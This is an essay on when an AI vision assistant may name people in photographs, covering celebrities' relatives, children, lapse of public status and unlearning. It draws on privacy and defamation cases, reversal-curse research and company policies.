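The film star's sister holds no office, doesn't seek an audience and has never been in a viral picture. People are curious about her only because of the star, and a model may be able to name her for the same reason.

### How a relative becomes recognisable

A photographer at a premiere wants pictures of the star, but the sister accompanying the star gets into the frame too. The caption describes her as the star's sister and may also include her name. If it does, a model can learn the family connection from the caption even if it never learns her face.

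The model can then name her without recognising her. It recognises the star, recalls that the star has a sister and gives that sister's name to the woman beside her. This is recognition by context, but it is also a guess, because the woman could be a stylist or another actress. (One model's wrong name for Mark Zuckerberg's wife may have come about in a similar way.)

A family likeness makes a guess that someone is a celebrity's relative more convincing, but not safe enough to rely on by itself. In an invented example, 200 photos show a star with an unidentified woman, who is the star's sister in 20 of them. The woman looks like the star in 18 of those 20 and in nine of the other 180. A model that answers "her sister" whenever it sees a likeness will be right 18 times out of 27, so a third of its answers will misidentify the woman.

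A family resemblance can also expose a star's sister when the star isn't in the picture. If a patient uploads a photo of his dentist and asks which celebrity she looks like, the answer may reveal whose sister she is. Asking who a child looks like can be crueller. In a later appeal, a barrister described the case of an English newspaper that had published a child's photo to encourage readers to speculate that a politician was the father. An assistant should decline to judge from faces whether two people are related, unless the user has a good reason to ask and the people in the photos have agreed.

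### From the star to the relative, but not back

Language models can often name a celebrity's parents but fail to name the celebrity when given a parent. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, supplying 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers gave it the parent's name from each pair and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right.

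"The Reversal Curse" attributes this result to the fact that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". Web pages usually mention a star's mother in passages about the star, and few start from the mother. The researchers call their conclusions from the celebrity test tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have learned to avoid questions about individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent.

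Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who had directed a film that doesn't exist. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that supplied the description. When the sentences put the name first, it never gave the right name for such questions, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

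Newer research suggests that the problem has outlasted GPT-4. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that it persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because most facts appear only rarely. Also training the model on reversed text helped considerably. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), models trained on husband-and-wife or parent-and-child facts in one direction scored zero when tested in the other. Adding specially written training sentences raised the score to nearly 50%. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, avoid the problem.

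It is less clear how often a current commercial assistant would fail on questions about real celebrities' parents. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse, but illustrates it with the GPT-4 example from 2023.

The gap gives the sister some protection. A patient who knows only her name might not learn about the star from the model's memory, whereas someone with a photo of the star could easily get the sister's name. But Berglund and colleagues also found that models can reverse a fact without trouble when it is in the prompt. An assistant that searches the web adds such facts to its own prompt, so a developer can't rely on the reversal curse to keep the sister's connection private.

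### An heir's former wife and a prince's daughter

Courts have had to decide how much of a family's fame passes to an adult relative. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) concerned a woman who had married into one of America's wealthier industrial families. Time magazine reported that her husband had divorced her on grounds of extreme cruelty and adultery. The divorce court had never found her guilty of adultery, and a Florida jury awarded her $100,000 for libel.

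Time argued that she was a public figure because the divorce had attracted so much attention. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, saying that she had no special prominence in the affairs of society and that a rich couple's divorce was not a public controversy just because some readers found it interesting. She had to go to court to end her marriage, so she had hardly chosen to publicise it, and giving a few press conferences for inquiring reporters didn't change that. The justices still set the award aside and sent the case back, because no Florida court had found that Time was at fault.

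The same reasoning applies to the sister, since being born into a prominent family shouldn't make someone a public figure if marrying into one doesn't.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004) tested that idea on a far more famous family. Princess Caroline, the eldest daughter of Monaco's ruling prince, complained about German magazine photos of her riding, shopping, skiing and tripping over at a beach club. She represented the family at charity events but performed no function for the state. German courts had classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", who had to tolerate being photographed in public unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place.

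The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had failed to protect the private life of Princess Caroline of Monaco. German courts had classed her as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence". The court said this category might suit politicians exercising official functions, but not someone who interested the public solely because of her family. It also found that the photos contributed nothing to a debate of general interest. Two of the seven judges agreed with the result but doubted this reasoning. One of them, Ireneu Cabral Barreto, thought she was plainly a public figure because she had played a part in European public life for years.

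Princess Caroline of Monaco lost a second case over a photo from another skiing holiday. 5RB's *von Hannover v Germany (No. 2)* explains that a magazine had printed it with an article about the ill health of her father, then the reigning prince. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Von Hannover v Germany (No.2)* (2012), the judges accepted the German courts' refusal to ban the photo because the prince's health was a matter of general interest. They also considered the princess and her husband too well known to be ordinary private individuals, regardless of her official duties.

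Both cases involved skiing photos, and much of the difference between them lay in the accompanying article. An assistant that receives only the photo would have to judge from the user's question whether her name would help explain a public matter or merely reveal where she was on holiday. In the 2004 judgment, the court also called for more vigilance about technology that can store and reproduce personal data, which is a reason for an assistant to be more cautious than a magazine.

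### Children photographed with a famous parent

Courts protect a celebrity's young child more strongly than adult relatives, even though nobody is closer to the celebrity. In November 2004, a photographer with a long lens secretly photographed J. K. Rowling and her husband in an Edinburgh street with their 19-month-old son in a buggy. The Sunday Express magazine published the picture the following April, and the parents sued in the boy's name. The newspaper's publisher settled. A judge dismissed the claim against the only remaining defendant, the picture agency, because he thought people had no guarantee of privacy on an ordinary walk down the street.

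In *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Limited* (2008), also known as *Murray v Express Newspapers*, the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The boy had his own right to privacy and might reasonably expect it where his famous mother could not. Nobody would have taken or published the photo if he hadn't been her son. His parents had also taken care to keep their children out of the public eye, and the judges said the answer might be quite different for parents who used their children to gain publicity. The court decided only that the boy had an arguable case.

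*Weller v Associated Newspapers* went to a full trial. In October 2012 a photographer followed the musician Paul Weller while he was out in Los Angeles with his 16-year-old daughter and ten-month-old twins. Weller asked him to stop, and the photographer promised that the children's faces would be blurred. Mail Online published seven photos with the faces visible and gave the children's surname. The judge awarded the children £10,000 in total and banned further publication.

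The newspaper lost its appeal in the Court of Appeal's *Weller v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (2015). It had argued that the photos were innocuous, that English law gives nobody a right to their own image, and that California law allowed both the taking and the publication. The trial judge had relied on the photos showing the children's faces on a family outing and the article identifying them by surname. He contrasted these photos with shots of a street crowd that happened to include unknown children.

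That makes *Weller* the closest of these cases to what an assistant does. If a user uploads a street scene and the assistant supplies the surname, it identifies an unknown child as a celebrity's child. A court might see less harm in this because the assistant tells one user, whereas Mail Online told millions of readers. But the assistant would give the same answer to anyone who asked, including someone standing outside the child's school. Weller himself worried about his children's security when they went out with a nanny or grandmother.

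The Court of Appeal also considered children whose parents take them onto a red carpet. The judges said it was difficult to see how a young child could reasonably expect privacy there, because parents make such choices for their children. This rule is sensible for photos taken that evening, but it is a poor reason to let strangers identify the child at a bus stop ten years later. The child had no say in the decision, and the parents probably didn't consider that it might have this effect.

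California has focused on photographers' behaviour. A 2013 law, which the actors Halle Berry and Jennifer Garner campaigned for, increased the penalties for harassing a child because of a parent's job. Harassment can include following the child or lying in wait to take pictures without a parent's consent. The law doesn't address an assistant later naming the child from one of those pictures.

Children in family channels have a different problem because their parents do the filming. A channel that posts three videos a week for ten years publishes 1,560 videos, many with the child's name in the title. That is far more than the few dozen captioned photos that Hintersdorf and colleagues' large models needed to recognise most actors. A model could therefore recognise such a child more easily than it recognises many working actors, although the child's changing face would make recognition harder.

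In July 2024, Illinois became the first state to require family channels to set money aside for the children they feature. California, Minnesota and Utah have since passed similar laws. Minnesota and Utah also give people ways to have videos of their childhood taken down. These laws cover pay and published videos, so they don't remove what a model has already learned from the videos.

For a clip from a family channel, an assistant can identify the channel and leave out the child's name, which the user seldom needs. For a new photo of the child in a playground, it should identify neither the channel nor the child. It can, however, name a child actor in a still from a film that credits her. Software often misjudges age, so the assistant should treat anyone who might be under 18 as a child.

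### Relatives with a public life of their own

Some relatives become public figures in their own right. If the star's brother is elected mayor, an assistant can treat him like any other mayor. If he publishes a memoir about growing up with her and tours bookshops to promote it, he is seeking an audience, as the baker does. An assistant can name him in a photo from a book signing and mention the star, since he made the relationship his subject.

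A celebrity's relative who has posed for a magazine hasn't agreed to let strangers name them at the supermarket. Paul Weller's daughter had posed for Teen Vogue at about 14, and the newspaper argued that she was relatively experienced at being photographed. The trial judge still accepted that the pictures of her with her father at a café were an intrusion. An assistant could name her as a model on the magazine page without being entitled to name her in the café pictures.

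It also matters whether the relative or the press started the conversation. A sister who tells a red-carpet reporter that she is proud of the star is being polite, as Firestone may have been when she answered reporters' questions during her divorce, whereas a brother who sells family photos to a magazine is profiting from the connection.

Sometimes the relationship is the public issue. Suppose a mayor awards a road contract to her brother's company, and a resident has a photo of the two at the signing. An assistant can give the brother's name from the company's announcement because he took part in the deal and voters need to know about his relationship to the mayor. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the mayor's daughter, who happens to be standing behind them.

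### The sister at a premiere and at a clinic

A model could name a celebrity's relative only if it would name an unrelated person in their place in the same photo. This works better than naming relatives only for what they do themselves. That simpler rule handles the brother's book and contract well, but it would also let the model name the sister for her dentistry, which gives strangers no reason to identify her. The press regulator whose guidance the judges quoted in *Murray* used a similar test, asking whether a newspaper would write the same story about an ordinary person.

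At a premiere, the sister poses willingly for photographers, and many of the published captions name her. An assistant can repeat one of those captions, as it would for any guest. In a fan's own photo, it should name the star but not the woman beside her, because it wouldn't name an unknown dentist from her face. This will sometimes seem fussy, but the inconvenience is small because the fan could quickly find her name in the press coverage. A model that learned to recognize her face on the red carpet could also name her in photos taken anywhere else.

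The clinic case is easier because the sister has a much stronger privacy claim than the fashion model Naomi Campbell had in *Campbell v MGN* (2004). Campbell won in Britain's highest court over newspaper photos of her in the street outside the place where she had been receiving therapy for addiction. Most of the judges held that publishing the photos breached her reasonable expectation of privacy, even though she was one of the most photographed women in the world.

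| Photo | What the assistant can say |
|---|---|
| A press photo from the premiere, with a caption naming both sisters | Both names, and that they are sisters |
| A fan's own photo from the premiere | The star's name only |
| The sister at her dental practice, wearing a name badge | The name on the badge, without mentioning the star |
| The sister leaving a clinic where she is a patient | Neither her name nor the star's |

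If a photo shows a star collecting a relative from a clinic, the assistant should name neither woman, even though it would name the star almost anywhere else. A user who learns the star's name can search for her family and identify the relative.

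## Should permission to name a person lapse with time?

Suppose the councillor leaves office and goes back to teaching. Ten years later, a man still resents her vote on the school. He photographs a woman at a bus stop and asks an assistant who she is. The argument for naming the councillor rested on power she no longer has. Under a lapse rule, permission to name a person ends after a time or when attention has faded.

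People who leave public life reasonably expect strangers to forget them, and the public usually loses little when they do. Someone who committed a crime and then reformed has a further claim, because they could lose their job and friends if recognised. But if a councillor helped decide where to build a school, the school remains after she leaves office, and a historian of the town will want to know who voted for it. Public interest in her can also revive if she runs for office again, or if an auditor discovers years later that the building contract was corrupt.

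American judges have disagreed for nearly a century about whether permission to name a person lapses with time. Their cases concern films, magazines and books, but several decisions distinguish the story of an event from the identity of the person in it, and that distinction is also the main difficulty with photographs.

### A film heroine and a former prodigy

The plaintiff in the California Court of Appeal's *Melvin v. Reid* (1931) had been a prostitute and had been tried for murder and acquitted. She left that life in 1918 and married a year later. Her new friends knew nothing of her past until 1925, when the film *The Red Kimono* told her story under her maiden name and its makers advertised it as true. Her friends then abandoned her, according to her complaint.

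The judges held that the film-makers were free to use the events, which came from the public record of her trial. What they could not justify was adding her true name. The court thought that society wants people to reform and should let them get on with it, and that the film-makers had no better excuse than profit. (The case was at an early stage, so the court took her allegations as true and decided only that she could sue.)

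The Second Circuit's *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940) reached the opposite result. William James Sidis had lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16. He came to hate the attention, took a clerk's job that required no unusual mathematics, and tried to conceal his identity. In August 1937 the New Yorker tracked him to a rented room in Boston for a series called "Where Are They Now?" The article described his untidy room, his curious laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers.

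The judges called the article "a ruthless exposure" and conceded that it broke the strict privacy standard that the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis had proposed in 1890. They still ruled for the magazine, because Sidis had been a public figure and readers could legitimately want to know whether he had fulfilled his early promise.

By that reasoning, permission would rarely lapse, because people wonder what became of anyone who was famous and then disappeared, and Sidis's success at hiding made his story more interesting. The court accepted that some revelations might be intimate enough to "outrage the community's notions of decency", but thought truthful remarks about a public character's clothes, speech and habits usually would not.

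The New Yorker had to send someone to find Sidis. With an assistant that recognised faces, a streetcar passenger who photographed a clerk sorting his transfers could learn by accident that the clerk was Sidis.

### When an old crime is in the court record

Forty years after *Melvin*, the California Supreme Court's *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc* (1971) came close to a general rule that permission to name a person lapses with time. In 1956, two men hijacked a truck in Kentucky and fought a gun battle with the police. Eleven years later, a Reader's Digest article on truck theft described the crime and named one of the hijackers without giving the date. His 11-year-old daughter learned of the crime because of the article, and he alleged that she and his friends abandoned him.

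The court unanimously let him sue. It thought the hijacking was still worth reporting because old crimes can teach the public how criminals work, but it saw little purpose in naming him. While a case is open, publishing a suspect's name can bring witnesses forward and warn people. Once the case has closed and the offender has gone back to ordinary life, naming them usually only satisfies curiosity.

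The judges made an exception for someone who had "reattracted the public eye" by some independent means. They accepted that a few people, such as a political assassin, never leave public memory, and left a jury to decide whether a particular person was one of them. They wrote that for everyone else it would be "a crass legal fiction" to claim that a matter once public can never become private again.

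*Briscoe* lost most of its force when the California Supreme Court decided *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). The plaintiff had pleaded guilty in 1992 to being an accessory after the fact to a murder for hire and gone to prison. In 2001 a television documentary retold the crime and showed his photograph. By then he was a successful salesman who owned a business with his wife, and his clients and neighbours had not known about the conviction, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

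The plaintiff lost, even though nobody on the court disputed that he had become a respected member of the community and another court had given him a certificate of rehabilitation. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1975 that states may not punish the publication of truthful information from court records that are open to the public, and the California judges found nothing in that rule that depended on a record's age. They overruled *Briscoe* to the extent that it conflicted with the rule. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quoted the plaintiff's lawyer, who thought it fundamentally unfair to keep "exposing and re-exposing" a man who had already been punished for his crime. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

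One footnote in *Gates* matters more for photographs than the ruling itself. Both the conviction and the picture were in the court's records, so the judges did not decide what happens when a publisher uses other facts to link a person to an old crime. They quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says that pointing out where someone is now and who they are "raises quite a different problem". An assistant would do that if it recognised a man at a neighbour's barbecue as someone from an old trial.

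A company is still free to build *Briscoe*'s distinction into its own assistant, which would explain an old crime to anyone who asks but would not identify the offender in a new photo.

### Can a public figure become private again?

*Melvin*, *Briscoe* and *Gates* concern true statements. In defamation cases, which concern false statements, the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest Association* (1979) whether someone who was once a public figure must prove actual malice for the rest of their life.

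The plaintiff was a translator whose aunt and uncle had pleaded guilty to spying for the Soviet Union. In 1958 he failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage. Newspapers in Washington and New York printed 15 stories about this in six weeks, and then he largely returned to private life. In 1974 a book listed him as a Soviet agent. The lower courts treated him as a public figure and rejected his argument that time had made him private again. The majority of the Supreme Court held that he had never been a public figure, because the government had dragged him into the controversy. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether a person can stop being a public figure over time, and he had already dropped that argument.

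Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, would have decided the case solely on the 16 years that had passed. Blackmun reasoned that a man in the middle of a scandal can get reporters to print his side, but that this man could not have done so in 1974. He also thought that someone who spends years regaining his anonymity no longer accepts the risk of publicity. He admitted that this would expose historians to more lawsuits than reporters, but thought it fair because historians have time to check their facts. Justice William Brennan disagreed in his dissent, arguing that Soviet espionage, and this man's part in it, remained a legitimate topic of debate.

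Two years later the Sixth Circuit took a position close to Brennan's in *Street v. National Broadcasting Co* (1981). In 1931 two young white women in Alabama accused nine black youths of raping them on a freight train. All-white juries convicted the "Scottsboro boys" in notoriously unfair trials. One of the women later withdrew her accusation. The other remained the main witness, gave interviews for a time and then disappeared from public view. More than 40 years afterwards, NBC broadcast a drama that portrayed her as a liar, and she sued.

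The court held that a person who becomes a public figure in a particular controversy remains one when that controversy is discussed later. The judges argued that if reporters need room for error when they first cover events, so do historians who write about them later. They also doubted that old facts are easier to check, because witnesses forget and sources disappear.

Their answer to Blackmun's point about access to the press is less convincing. They said that former public figures who choose to comment on their past can still get a hearing. But NBC's film had stated that this woman was dead, and the network learned otherwise only when she got in touch after the broadcast, so it had no reason to seek her comments beforehand.

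Under *Street*, public-figure status is permanent but covers only one controversy, not the rest of the person's life. The judges cited a Fifth Circuit case about a woman whom a newspaper had linked romantically with Elvis Presley years after she left show business. The Fifth Circuit considered her still a public figure on that subject, but accepted that time might narrow the range of topics the status covers. The judges also cited a case about a retired basketball player who remained a public figure after nine years. This was largely because the game in question had marked the debut of Bill Russell, who was still a star, so interest in the game could outlast the player's own fame.

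Under the *Street* rule, a model could name the councillor in an old picture of the school debate for as long as anyone cares about the school, but the rule would give no reason to name her in a picture of her at the bus stop.

### How Europe separates a name from old news

European law provides a way to weaken the link between a person and old information without deleting the information. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man complained that searches for his name still led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced property sale to recover his debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name once the information is no longer relevant, even if it is true and the newspaper is allowed to keep it online. The person's role in public life can outweigh this right, which lawyers call the right to be forgotten.

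Delisting does little to protect people from an assistant that starts from a photograph. It removes a page from the results for a person's name, but the page still appears in other searches. Someone with a stranger's picture doesn't have the name yet, so the assistant would search for the picture or a description of the event. It could then find the delisted page and give the user the connection between name and event that delisting was meant to hide.

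*NT1 and NT2 v. Google* (2018) shows how much depends on what a person has done since a conviction. The English High Court kept both businessmen anonymous. NT1 had served a four-year sentence for conspiracy to account falsely in the late 1990s, and NT2 had received six months in the early 2000s for conspiracy to intercept communications. Both convictions were "spent", meaning that enough time had passed for English law to treat them for most purposes as if they had never happened. The judge ordered Google to delist the links about NT2 because he had admitted his guilt and shown remorse, and his past had little bearing on his current work. NT1 lost because he was still in business, had shown no remorse and had misled people about his record, so the information could still be useful to people who dealt with him.

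In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights went beyond search results to a newspaper's own archive. In 1994 the newspaper Le Soir had named a doctor who caused a fatal road accident. He served his sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. Two years later the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with an X in the online version, and the Grand Chamber, the European court's largest panel, upheld the order by 12 votes to five. It considered how long ago the events took place, whether the article still had any current or historical interest, how well known the man was, how he had behaved since, and what harm the article did him. It also considered how easily people could find the article and how much the change would restrict the press.

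The printed newspaper still contains the doctor's name, and the online article still describes the accident. This outcome is close to what the California judges wanted in *Melvin* 92 years earlier, though the five dissenters were also reasonable to worry about the integrity of archives. If enough people replace their names with an X, a historian will struggle to tell whether one driver caused three accidents or three drivers caused one each.

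Google receives far more of these requests than any court. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), a team mostly from Google, studied 3.2 million web addresses that people had asked the company to delist over five years. In Google's figures from early 2018, nearly nine in ten requesters were private individuals. Over about two years, politicians and other government officials had asked Google to delist roughly 34,000 addresses, and other public figures such as celebrities about 41,000. Google delisted somewhat under half of all the addresses it considered.

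Those figures cover only people who made requests, and they are not a fair sample of the people old pages harm. In the study by Bertram and colleagues, just 1,000 requesters made 16% of the requests, and law firms and reputation-management companies were among the most frequent. A company that let permission to name someone lapse only on request should expect the same pattern, with a property developer's lawyer asking promptly and the man at the wedding never learning that he could ask.

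Wikipedia's editors start from the opposite principle, that notability is not temporary. Once reliable sources have covered a subject in enough depth to justify an article, the subject doesn't need continuing coverage to keep it. This makes sense for an encyclopedia, which would otherwise have to delete articles about 19th-century prime ministers who are no longer in the news. It would be a poor rule for naming people in photos. Someone who opens an article about a retired politician already knows his name and wants the history, but the same rule would let a model name an old man to anyone who photographed him in a park, even if they had no interest in his past.

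### When the person has died

One principle the judges in *Melvin* listed from earlier cases was that the right of privacy "dies with the person". The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, does not cover the dead either, though member states may make their own rules. For ten years after a person's death, Germany's law on portraits generally requires the consent of close relatives to publish that person's picture.

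Meanwhile, the reasons for naming the person can grow stronger. A local archive may have a photograph of 40 workers outside a mill in 1910 and want to know who they were. None of them was ever famous, so a threshold based on fame would leave them all unnamed. Yet naming them exposes nobody and may please their great-grandchildren. Alan Turing, whom OpenAI once used as the example in an open question about naming people, is an even easier case.

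An assistant would probably be bad at recognising mill workers by face, since few of them have captioned photos online. It could help more by reading a list of names on the back of the print or by searching the archive's catalogue. A confident but wrong guess would do lasting damage, because nobody in the picture can correct it and the name may pass into several family trees.

Relatives still have an interest in privacy after a person dies. If a child dies in a fire and a stranger uploads a picture from the family's memorial page, the parents have as strong a reason to be left alone as they had before the fire. A photo of a dead man can also identify his daughter if it shows them together. The ten-year period in German law is arbitrary, but it reflects how grief and the need for family privacy fade gradually after a death.

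A model must also be right about who is dead. NBC got this wrong even though it employs people to check. An assistant has less to go on and may confuse two people with the same name or repeat a hoax. The age of the photograph is a safer guide than a report of a death, because almost everyone in a picture taken 110 years ago has died, including those who were babies at the time. For a more recent picture of an obscure person, the assistant should assume that the person is alive unless it has a reliable obituary.

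### Four ways to write a lapse rule

A developer could set a fixed term, such as five years after a person leaves office or after the event that made them known. The term could restart whenever the person does something new in public, which would turn *Briscoe*'s exception into a rule. The assistant could instead check, each time a user asks, whether the person still receives news coverage. Or permission could last until the person asks to end it, as in *Google Spain*.

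The table shows how each rule would apply to a new photo of the former councillor or the man at the wedding, if a developer had initially allowed the model to name both.

| Rule | The councillor, ten years after leaving office | The man in the 2016 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | The model stopped naming her halfway through | The model named him until 2021 |
| Five years, restarting with each public act | It names her again if she stands for election | It names him for longer if he speaks up to complain |
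| A check for current coverage | It names her if the local paper revisits the school vote | It names him whenever the joke returns to the news |
| A request | It names her until she asks it to stop | It names him until he asks it to stop |

No lapse rule protects the man at the wedding when he most needs it, because the model names him while the most people are looking for him and stops when hardly anyone cares. A lapse rule is only suitable for ending a permission that made sense to begin with, so it cannot replace deciding whether the model should ever have named him.

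A fixed term is easy to apply but hard to justify, as NT1's sentence shows. When he was convicted, the law never allowed a four-year sentence like his to become spent. Parliament later changed the limits, and when the new ones took effect in 2014, his conviction was old enough that most people had to ignore it, though nothing about him or the crime had changed. A five-year limit on naming would be too long for a junior councillor who served for six months and too short for a minister whose worst decision comes to light in year seven.

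Restarting the term with new public acts solves the problem of the politician who returns, but the developer must then define a public act. Standing for election and publishing a memoir both count. Writing to a newspaper to correct a false story about oneself should not, just as answering an allegation didn't count against the plaintiff in *Wells v. Liddy*. Other people's acts should not count either, or anyone who wanted the man at the wedding named could restart his term by reposting the picture.

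Checking current coverage keeps up with events best, but the assistant has to identify a person before it can run the check. It would have to identify the woman at the bus stop and look her up, even if it then withheld her name from the user. Any record of the search would still connect her with a time and place. If she isn't the former councillor, the assistant would also have looked up the wrong woman.

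The check can also keep attention alive. Suppose that people ask an assistant about a fading viral figure 10,000 times in a month. One in 1,000 posts the answer, and each post prompts 500 more people to ask. The first 10,000 questions then lead to ten posts and 5,000 further questions, which lead to 2,500 more, and so on. If *R* is the number of new questions that each question causes, then

total questions = first questions / (1 − *R*), as long as *R* is below 1

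Here *R* is 0.5, so the assistant answers 20,000 questions in all. If each post prompted 900 people, *R* would be 0.9 and the total would be 100,000. At 1,000 people a post, *R* would reach 1 and the attention would never die down. The figures are invented, and in practice people would eventually lose interest. But if the new posts, or articles about them, count as coverage, the assistant would be helping to create the evidence it relies on.

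Relying on requests leaves the decision to the person who knows most about the harm, but she must find out which companies' models can name her, contact each company and prove who she is. If the company blocks her name, the block may also affect other people who share it. If it blocks her face, it must store a template of her face so that the software can recognise her and withhold her name, even though she wants no system to recognise her. Suing can make matters worse, as it did for the man in *Google Spain*, whose case made him far better known than his debts had.

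### What a trained model remembers

All four rules assume that the developer can change what a model says about someone. A model's knowledge from training stops at a fixed date, but companies and their customers may use the model for years afterwards. If the training data end in January and the councillor steps down in May, the model will go on treating her as a councillor unless it looks her up. A developer can filter the answers of a model it runs itself, but it can't do this for copies of an openly released model that people have already downloaded.

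Deleting the person's photos from the collection and training the model again from the beginning would be the cleanest solution, but far too expensive to repeat for each request. Researchers are therefore working on unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. One common method trains the model to do badly on the examples it should forget while still doing well on the rest. It looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

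error on what to keep − λ × error on what to forget

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight forgetting gets. The model keeps the name if λ is too low, but it may lose other people's names or its ability to describe a face at all if λ is too high.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) introduced FIUBench, a test of this kind of forgetting. The researchers trained a vision-language model on the faces of invented people and facts about them, then tried to make it forget. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned about each one and put nobody's privacy at risk. They scored how thoroughly the model forgot and how useful it remained for everything else.

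None of the four standard unlearning methods did well on both scores. One of them, preference optimisation, generally trains a model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know" to the private fact. The ordinary scores gave a different result for how well this method worked than a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular example was in its training data. A model may still store a name it has learned to withhold, and someone with access to the weights might be able to recover it.

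The FIUBench result is two years old, and newer methods may do better. But a real celebrity's face is probably harder to remove than an invented one, because the invented people entered the model in a single round of extra training, while a real person's name and face may come from hundreds of web pages, some of which also show friends, relatives and colleagues. To help the film star's sister, a method would have to remove her name and leave the star's. For the man at the wedding, it would have to remove any link between the picture and his name while still letting the model explain the joke.

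Even perfect unlearning would not stop an assistant with web access from looking the name up again. A developer who wants a lapse rule to work must therefore apply it to the assistant's final answer, wherever the assistant got the name.

### The former councillor and the sleeping guest

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by attaching permission to the photograph instead of the person. A press picture of the councillor voting on the school records an official act, and time doesn't change that, so an assistant can name her in it 10 or 50 years later. In a new picture of her at the bus stop, where she is doing nothing official, the setting rule would have left her unnamed even while she was in office, so permission doesn't need an expiry date to protect her now.

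The lapse of permission still matters when the setting is misleading. Suppose someone photographs the former councillor in the council chamber, where she is attending a meeting as a resident. A model relying on old training data might identify her as a sitting councillor, which would expose her and misinform the user. Before naming anyone as an official, the assistant should check the council's current list of members. This check is about the office, so it doesn't require searching for the woman or leave a record of queries about her.

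If she gives evidence at a public inquiry into the school contract, the *Street* rule applies, since the inquiry continues the controversy she took part in. An assistant can name her in pictures of her testimony, preferably by using the inquiry's witness list or her nameplate. Once she walks out to the car park, she is again entitled to be left alone. If she runs for office again, her new candidacy justifies naming her at campaign events without reviving the old permission.

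An assistant often won't know when a photo was taken. A caption, a scanned newspaper page or the user may provide the date. Otherwise, the assistant should treat the photo as new, because a historian can usually supply a date and loses little by being asked for one.

The man at the wedding never gave permission to be named, so there is no permission to lapse. The assistant can keep explaining the 2016 picture without his name for as long as people share it. The case would be harder if he had given one cheerful interview in 2017 and regretted it by 2026. The interview would have been a good reason to name him in connection with the picture. But he holds no power, and the joke makes sense without his name, so the assistant should stop naming him if he asks.

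## Where should the threshold fall?

A developer has to write one rule for the councillor, the baker, the man asleep at the wedding and the film star's sister, and the assistant has to apply it within seconds. Four photos are enough to show how six possible rules differ. The first shows the councillor speaking from the platform at a public meeting, with no nameplate in front of her. The second is a stranger's snapshot of the baker on a train. The third is the 2016 picture of the man asleep at the wedding, and the fourth is a photo a fan took of the star at a premiere with her sister beside her. Under a good rule, the assistant would name the councillor, leave the baker and the sister unnamed, and explain the joke about the sleeping man without saying who he is.

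### Six rules and four photos

The best argument for never naming anyone by face is that nobody has to decide who is public. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the GPT-4 image model refused to recognise even prominent people who had died. Another asked who would be responsible for drawing the line, and thought that refusing to identify anyone was the simplest and most effective way to keep such models safe. Anthropic and Amazon have rules of this kind. The cost is that some pictures mean little without a name. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, describe what Facebook's automatic captions for blind users made of a photo of President Kennedy in his car in Dallas, moments before his murder: "Ten people, car." (That software couldn't write full sentences either, so the lack of names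 was only part of the problem.)

Letting a model name anyone it recognises requires no list of public figures or numerical threshold for fame, because recognition roughly follows fame. In 2023 OpenAI's image model could recognise the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but nobody else at the company, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Gemini came closest to this rule in Max Woolf's test. The rule is least reliable for people between famous and private. The OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal warned that for a person "on the threshold of being famous", the model might invent a name, such as by giving one technology executive another's name.

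A numerical cut-off is predictable. The baker can check her own follower count, and a company can't quietly make an exception for someone it dislikes. Meta uses a million followers as one of its tests for which insults to remove, though not for naming faces. If a vision model used that cut-off for photos, it wouldn't name the councillor at her own meeting. It could name the baker on a train once she had a million followers, even though nothing about her train journeys had changed.

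With a closed list, people decide who is public before anyone uploads a photo, and an opt-out lets those on the list leave. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) found no consensus on what "celebrity" means, so it advised Google to list only people who had "actively and deliberately sought a role in public life". It also warned that celebrities can be vulnerable, for example if they agreed to the use of their image without understanding what that involved. OpenAI was considering an opt-out like Google's in 2023. An opt-out works only for people who know they are on a list, and the sister might not. BSR also expected that once officials knew media companies could use such a list to find particular people in their footage, they would more often demand that the companies remove footage or say where someone had been.

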